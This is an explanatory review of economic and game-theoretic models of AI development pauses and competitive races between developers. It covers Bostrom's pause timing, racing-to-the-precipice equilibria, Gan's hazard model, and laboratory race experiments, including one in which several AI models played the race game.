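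The lengths of the pauses come almost directly from the assumed rates of progress. The best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where Bostrom assumes, without measurements, that research slows down. Waiting while research is most productive is still reasonable, but the plan works only if the finished system does little harm while researchers study it. A developer that already uses the system for its own work faces some of the danger during the pause. Bostrom notes that systems close to superintelligence could also make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If such systems doubled the death rate, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to about 7 months.

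A pause that responds to evidence does better than one of fixed length. Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Developers then launch sooner after passes and later after failures. This improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. The average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and rises from 1.3 years to 3.2 in another. This policy resembles the threshold version of quality first, because test results decide the launch date. It helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

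### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several are about timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and the benefits of superintelligence would never arrive.

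A pause could also push development into secrecy or into less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would shift work towards the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real danger, and strict enforcement could require a system of control that remains after it is no longer needed.

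The danger of pausing depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, which also makes it easier to keep in place for too long. A worldwide ban leaves fewer places for the work to move to, but is the most likely to become permanent. He sees more promise in a limited agreement under which leading countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their computing centres are idle.

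Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these harms, so the list cannot show that pauses do more harm than good. One critic on LessWrong replied that many of the items describe pauses that fail. For example, a pause that also covered chips and algorithms would not lead to a sudden jump. This is a fair point about design, but governments would still have to implement the better design, and Bostrom's examples show what could go wrong if they did not.

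### Other ways to save lives, and worse ways to fail

Fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without it. Bostrom models this as a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system is ready. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 in one scenario, and to nearly 15 if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Critics on LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, even though it could change the best launch date so much. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but said progress had been slow so far.

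Other readers objected that some outcomes are worse than death. Superintelligence might leave many people in permanent servitude, for instance to whoever controlled it. The now-or-never model values a failed launch at zero further years of life, so it leaves out such outcomes. Including them would lower every risk limit and usually lengthen the best delay.

### Counting future generations

All these results count only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live, and shows that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. If, for example, humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of that future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of roughly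 that length, and the deaths of people alive today would hardly affect the calculation.

The case for such enormous delays assumes that humanity would survive the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. In this model, the best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. This is the break-even condition with the extinction rate in place of the death rate.

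The next table applies the rule to a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. It leaves out the small term from Bostrom's appendix.

| What a year of waiting puts at risk | Yearly rate | Launch once risk falls to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, with an average of 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% | 5 months |
| Existing people, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 7% | 10 years |
| Humanity's survival, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

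The whole difference comes from the rate in the second column. That rate also explains why Binder expects individual actors to take bigger risks than humanity should. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher yearly danger than the whole species does, so it will deploy sooner. Better safety methods could then backfire. If a new method cut the risk from 10% to 5%, a government willing to accept a 7% risk would deploy at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

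Even a modest concern for future people changes Bostrom's 2026 results. A reader on LessWrong recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

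Commentators disagree about whether people have such a concern. Jan Kulveit, another critic, objected that counting only existing people's own years of life leaves out their wish for their children to be happy and the world to continue. A supporter of Bostrom's approach answered that the way people save, vote and have children shows little interest in the distant future. The supporter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a simple question about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. That is some evidence against assuming that most people give the far future overwhelming weight, but someone could give it much less weight and still be willing to sacrifice a tenth of a 1,100-year life.

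In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the models do not by themselves support any policy. He told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and he treats it as one of several views that deserve some weight. On that reading, the paper shows what existing people could lose from a delay, and someone who also cares about future generations should wait longer.

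### Wealth instead of longer life

The benefit in Bostrom's models is mostly extra life. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long society should run a dangerous AI that makes people richer. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Society should continue as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth.

Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. At that value, an extinction risk of 1% a year is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is below the 10% threshold for stopping, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and at the same risk society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

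How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a total extinction risk of 33%. At a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the left side of the condition is 12% from the start, and society should not run the AI at all. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations, so they show how sensitive the decision is but can't establish which decision is right.

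The number of future people cancels out in this model, because each of them stands to gain the extra wealth and to lose their life. The kind of benefit matters far more. At a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth would raise a person's wellbeing by only about a sixth, whereas the benefit in Bostrom's basic model is 35 times as many years of life. That is why Jones becomes much more willing to accept risk once AI also lowers the death rate.

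Jones's simple model has no safety research, so society gains nothing from a pause except time without the danger. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include pauses that make AI safer. Houlden's original program compared each launch date only with nearby ones, and a correction in August 2025 revealed further cases in which pausing is best. The break-even condition has the same weakness, because it covers only the next year. If safety research is slow now but will speed up later, a long delay can be worthwhile even if a one-year delay is not.

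## Models of competition between developers

A developer can accept every argument for waiting and still refuse to wait alone. Suppose it holds a model back for six months of safety work. Its customers switch to a rival's better model, and it loses revenue that would have paid for chips and salaries. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems leave. Governments listen to the leading companies, so the developer also loses influence over regulation. A less careful rival then builds the leading system, perhaps only a few months later than the careful developer would have, so the pause adds little safety and leaves a worse developer in charge of later development.

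In the policy it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic adds that responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". In June 2026, the company argued that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation the company wanted (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US developers and policymakers similarly fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

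Anthropic earns money by developing AI, so its explanation of why it must continue needs an independent check. Economists and philosophers have provided one by working out what self-interested developers would do under stated assumptions. Many of them start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two developers does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

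*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning to dispute it. It argues that a developer cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. The dilemma also depends on how developers rank the outcomes. A developer that fears catastrophe more than it wants to win may prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. It would then need only some confidence that its rival will hold back in order to hold back itself.

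### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a single decision by each of n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

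A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But it would have won anyway in 1 case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

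s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 80%. If the enmity between two teams is halved, they choose complete safety.

The next table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the probability of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
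|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge of capabilities raises the danger in every row. When everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous. Adding teams also usually raises the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

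If enmity is the problem, sharing the prize should help, because the losers then gain from a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* tests this in the same model. When no clear leader has emerged, an agreement to share the prize can in theory bring complete safety and raise every developer's expected payoff. Developers gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, but one that already expects to win has less reason to sign.

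### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building the system has a negative expected value for them.

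For example, suppose that a successful system is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $150 billion, and that the probability of catastrophe is 50% whichever firm wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −$25 billion. Losing is worth −$75 billion, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm would prefer that nobody built the system, but if somebody is going to build it, each would rather win than lose.

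According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions. An industry-wide rule would relieve them of the pressure to keep up. The model also complicates proposals to restrict computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings the system sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also lower the risk, because each firm then has enough to spend on safety as well.

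*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies the same subtraction to the date of launch. Let V be the value of the AI to whichever of two rivals launches first, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss that a catastrophe would cause each of them, and I the cost of launching. If the second developer gets no share of a success, the payoffs are

leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

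follower: −(1 − π) × D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π × V is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80%, I is $10 billion and D is $1,000 billion. A developer that fears its rival will launch as soon as V exceeds $12.5 billion, but the launch has a positive expected value for it only if V exceeds $262.5 billion. The paper calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper figure rises to $512.5 billion and the lower one does not change, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

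A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Launching first then avoids an expected loss of $100 billion, ten times the cost of the launch, so the developer would launch even an AI with no commercial value. This "saviour premium" is a mathematical version of the argument about losing influence. It reveals a weakness in that argument, because two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one when at most one of them is right, and the belief makes both hurry.

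The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to give the follower a share of the prize. In this example, the share would have to be about 49% to delay the launch until it benefits the two developers combined. The second is a deposit that a developer loses if it launches without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D, or $2,000 billion, which no developer could pay, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

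All of this assumes that holding back does not reduce the danger, because the rival is about to launch a system that is no safer. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back. If a developer's restraint gave its rival time to do more safety work, the two loss terms would no longer be equal, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

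### When danger slows the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that restraint by the leader reduces the danger. Two firms can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. Catastrophe is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. A leader that pauses therefore protects its rival as well as itself.

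Whether the firms race depends on how the danger compares with the profit they would give up. As an illustration, suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 6%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety, they grow by 2%, so mutual restraint costs each firm 2 percentage points of growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up half of its own 10%, or 5 points. Suppose also that the yearly risk of catastrophe is the same at any distance above the threshold. There are then three cases:

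- Below 2% a year, the firms race, because the danger is too small to justify even mutual restraint.
- Between 2% and 5%, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria. Each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above 5%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Mutual restraint still is.

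So a sufficiently high risk can end this race, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* no risk is high enough. The two results are compatible because the developers in this race can still slow down and lower the danger for everyone, while the developer in *Strategic Preemption* faces a rival that is ready to launch.

The middle case fits the complaint that no developer can stop first without losing out. Both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. This small loss is enough to keep the leader racing unless it expects the rival to slow down too. The firms can create that expectation if each keeps to the safe pace and threatens to race forever once either exceeds it.

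If safety has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that otherwise produces restraint, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Developers who want a mutual slowdown therefore have a reason to start it before the gap becomes large.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose rivals learn of a firm's internal progress only through a release six months later. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle case, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

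This contradicts the table from *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge of rivals always increases the danger. The teams there choose once and cannot respond to one another, so the leader learns only how little care its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, which discourages rivals from speeding up. In *Strategic Preemption*, inspection calms a race while it confirms that the rival is far from launching, but it may set off a sprint once the rival is close. Real developers watch and respond to one another over months, so openness seems more likely to help them than to hurt them, at least until the last stage.

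### How Gan's model works

None of these models estimates how much faster developers go when they compete. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate this for three developers in the AI Futures Project's scenario. In that scenario, going from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months at full speed. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, capability research uses 50% of the computing power and safety research uses 5%.

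The arrival date depends on how much research a developer accumulates. Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power used, so it doubles every year. Better models also speed up research, but they do so equally at a given level of capability, whatever share the developer chose. If a developer gives a constant x% of its computing power to capability research, the research it has accumulated after T months is proportional to

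√x × (2^(T ÷ 12) − 1).

Every developer needs the same total to finish. Setting this expression equal to its value at 50% and 18 months gives

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(50 ÷ x) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1).

If the developer halves its research share to 25%, then √(50 ÷ 25) is 1.414 and 2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1 is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, so the right-hand side is 3.586. Since 2^1.842 is 3.586, T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only 4.1 months, for two reasons. First, because of the square root, half the computing power still gives 71% of the research speed. At a constant research speed, this would stretch 18 months to 25.5. Second, a slower developer does more of its research later, when it has more computing power.

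Gan measures danger by the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

hazard = (danger of the current level + danger of each step × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge).

When safety research has 5% of the computing power, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. A year's growth cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. If H is the total hazard from start to finish, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the scenario, H is 1.39 at full speed, so the probability is 75%.

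As in Gan's earlier model, going slower builds safety knowledge but adds months of exposure, and in this scenario the knowledge matters more. Three-quarters of the hazard comes from the second half of the capability range, which a full-speed developer crosses in the last three months, so slowing down adds time mostly before the hazard is greatest. When all three developers halve their research share, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%.

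### Why the developers race

Each developer in the model has a business to protect and a chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. Half of the industry's total value is in the prizes and half is in the businesses. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning. A developer one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with one-third if all three are level.

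If one developer delays for another month, its expected payoff falls by 0.25% because its money arrives later and by a further 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, or 2.75% in all. The delay also reduces the danger, but each developer's work creates a third of the danger, so a month's delay by one developer removes only a third of what a joint delay would. A joint delay would therefore have to lower H by three times 2.75%, or about 0.083, before any one developer would agree to its part.

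A common rule limits every developer at once, so nobody's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in danger counts. The month is then worthwhile if it lowers H by as little as 0.0025, one thirty-third as much.

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality together produce this difference. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on everyone else. When a developer slows down, two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals, and the developer ignores that share. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each of these forces. The 37 months in the second row come from the arrival formula.

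| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to arrival | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points, and the shares due to the contest and the hazard externality depend on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first closes 42 points, which leaves 27 points, or 39%, for the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept three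 times as much of it for any advantage, including a better chance of winning the prize.

If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The common rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The common rule in the table is not necessarily best for society, because it maximizes the developers' joint profits and leaves out deaths in a catastrophe or during a wait of almost six years. The last row shows that a mild rule can leave a high risk, since with a delay of at most 12 months, the best constant research share still leaves a risk of 47%. A 12-month pause lowered the risk to 15% in Gan's earlier work, but that pause came at the start and moved research computing power to safety, whereas safety's share stays at 5% here.

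More competitors raise the risk of catastrophe, as in most of the other models. The probability is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four, assuming that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, some developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

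### What one careful developer can achieve

Suppose only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%. Its two rivals reduce their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. With a milder limit of 10%, the probability falls to 68% if one developer adopts it and to 52% if all three do, so a single developer achieves only a slightly larger fraction of the full reduction, about 30%.

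Under the paper's formulas, a careful developer that keeps to the limit arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one-third to about 1%. A promise to keep to the limit would be hard to believe, since the developer would gain by breaking it.

Even so, a fall of 18 percentage points is substantial. In the worked example of the expected-loss rule, a fall of 0.01 percentage points justified a month's delay for the world. The model therefore supports the claim that a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone, but not the stronger claim that slowing down alone is useless.

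It also leaves out the main part of the objection, because it treats all three developers as equally careful, so the danger is the same whichever one leads. If the safest developer were the one to slow down, its restraint would achieve less than 27% and might even do harm. Restraint would achieve more if the developer's example made a common rule more likely. None of these models includes an estimate of either effect.

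The models also disagree about how rivals respond. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times one developer's business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's main case sets the prize at exactly three times. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the response in the middle range depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Economists therefore cannot yet predict whether rivals would slow down or speed up if a developer paused in the hope that they would follow.

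### Safety budgets and open source

In Gan's model, requiring more safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe much less than limiting speed does. If every developer gives 25% of its computing power to safety instead of the usual 5%, but speed is not limited, racing developers put the other 75% into capability research and the probability falls only to 53.6%. A common rule on speed lowers it to 5.8% with safety research still at 5%, and to 4.1% with safety research at 25%.

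More safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so the developers go faster and undo part of the benefit. For the same reason, Gan expects voluntary safety audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, to lower the risk without slowing the race. But the fall to 53.6% is still more than 21 points, slightly more than one developer achieves by almost stopping its research.

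A more surprising result is that open source could replace the common rule. If every developer immediately published its findings about capability, nobody could get ahead, and all would share the same frontier and the full danger of advancing it. They would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, so some of the competition would return. Gan also models only the danger of misaligned AI, not what criminals or foreign rivals could do with published findings. These omissions are too large for the result to justify publishing everything.

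### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan's figures describe a scenario and do not measure any real company. They rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on an assumption that developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research. Gan then works out how strongly the prize must depend on speed for developers to choose that share, so the model cannot show that competition drives today's developers to their present speed. If the prize depended half as strongly on speed, developers would put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it depended twice as strongly, the figures would be 95% and 81%.

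The method fails when the full-speed journey takes less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50% an equilibrium. Each month at a dangerous level carries so much risk that hurrying through has a safety benefit of its own. If the contest is kept at its original strength instead, the developers race at 95%.

The method also fails if the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although for a broader question. A reader who accepts those figures can't use Gan's split between the contest and the hazard externality, but would still expect a race.

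A more basic weakness is that the payoffs leave out revenue from customers. As a result, racing developers with a 25% safety budget can leave no computing power for customers, which would bankrupt a real company. The omission also explains why the common rule looks so extreme, with almost 95% of computing power serving customers and hardly any improving the product. Each developer also fixes its research share at the start, so none can react when a rival pulls ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows such reactions, but it has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research.

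Gan's common rule binds every developer because the model has no foreign ones. A rule that bound only American companies would look more like restraint by some of the competitors, which is the fear Axios describes. All these models also assume that developers calculate their interests correctly, which real people may not do.

The value of coming first matters in every model, and nobody knows how large it is. *Strategic Preemption* assumes in its main case that the winner takes everything. RAND, an American research institute, sets out one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead wears away, as it has with earlier technologies, and another in which advanced AI may be different enough for the leader to stay ahead permanently. In Gan's model, for example, if the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing developers cut their research share from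 50% to 8.4%, and the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 49% without any rule.

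## Experiments in which people race

Researchers can test the race models by paying people to play a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy".

### The rules of the game

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a company 1 step and an Unsafe move advanced it 1.5. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit of game money, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The safety tax was therefore half a step and 1.4 units per round, whatever the other player did.

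The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan around a known final round. The average was nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

Playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. Its probability was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

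The table applies these rules to a nine-round race and gives each player's expected earnings in units.

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | One Unsafe move first, then Safe, against a player who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum of 10%, two players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe than if both always play Safe, so Unsafe play in that group isn't a mistake. Once the maximum passes about 13%, they do better if both always play Safe. But this restraint is hard to sustain because, as the last column shows, a single Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to take the whole prize at little risk.

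Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times. Those who finished received £2 for taking part, and the prize was worth another £2.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general taste for risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. They measured this taste by having each player choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

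Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The gamble a person chose did not predict how they played either.

The 10% group did play Unsafe more often, at 64.0%. But the researchers added this group only after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

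### How players reacted to each other

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent's previous move. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round rather than Safe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.61). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

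That figure applies to players whose own last move was Safe. For those who had just played Unsafe, the opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.7. The preregistered analysis, which lets the general level of Unsafe play vary between pairs, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.28, just short of statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions within them, although early imitation could have created those differences.

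The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.3 times as high for each further step behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the researchers exclude the player's first move. But among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. A player's previous moves also determine the gap between players, so none of these figures isolates cause and effect.

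### Four strategies

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population of 100 players who each follow one of four strategies:

- Always play Safe.
- Always play Unsafe.
- Start with Safe, then copy the opponent's last move.
- Start with Unsafe, then copy the opponent's last move.

In the model, players compare their earnings with another player's and tend to adopt the strategy that earns more, though they occasionally switch at random. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predictions for a population that responds strongly to earnings. The table compares these predictions with what people did from the second round on.

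| Maximum risk | Most common strategy in the model | Predicted Unsafe moves | Actual Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Start Unsafe, then copy | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Start Safe, then copy | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model comes close to the real figures only when its players hardly respond to earnings. At the best-fitting setting, a player comparing two strategies has only a 55% chance of adopting one that earns 20 units more. A model that noisy will produce middling rates of Unsafe play under many rules, so the good fit is weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

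The prediction for 90% also depends on the fact that the player who comes second in this game escapes the setback. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the opponent stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but keeps 16.6 units over nine rounds. Two players who always play Unsafe can expect only 6.8 units each. In a race to build transformative AI, a catastrophe would hit the loser as well.

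The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because nobody played without a rival. Players could not talk, agree on a rule or do research that made speed less dangerous. They were members of the public playing for a few pounds, whereas the managers of an AI company answer to investors, lawyers and colleagues, and have far more to lose.

### Races in which the follower gives up

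Older experiments on patent races cast doubt on the idea that falling behind makes people race harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people in Montreal played 470 two-player races. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players bought points, each gained an extra one.

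Players made the most effort when they were tied. In the longer races, tied players bought an average of 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. The order was the same in the shorter races. About 95% of players who began with a lead won.

The results probably differ from those of the AI race because catching up had a different cost. Kassab and Xie's followers had to pay for every extra point and lost the money if they lost the race, while Fernández Domingos and Han's followers earned more straight away by playing Unsafe. A developer that is behind can be in either position. Buying more chips to catch up is expensive and may fail, while skipping a month of tests saves money at once. Trailing developers might therefore spend less on research overall and still cut more corners.

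Other patent race experiments give mixed results. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, although the theory being tested predicted that they would. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finish. Voluntary agreements between developers could likewise break down when the developers are close to transformative AI.

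### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game, each in 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano played Unsafe least often, at 17% of the time, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average of 56%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

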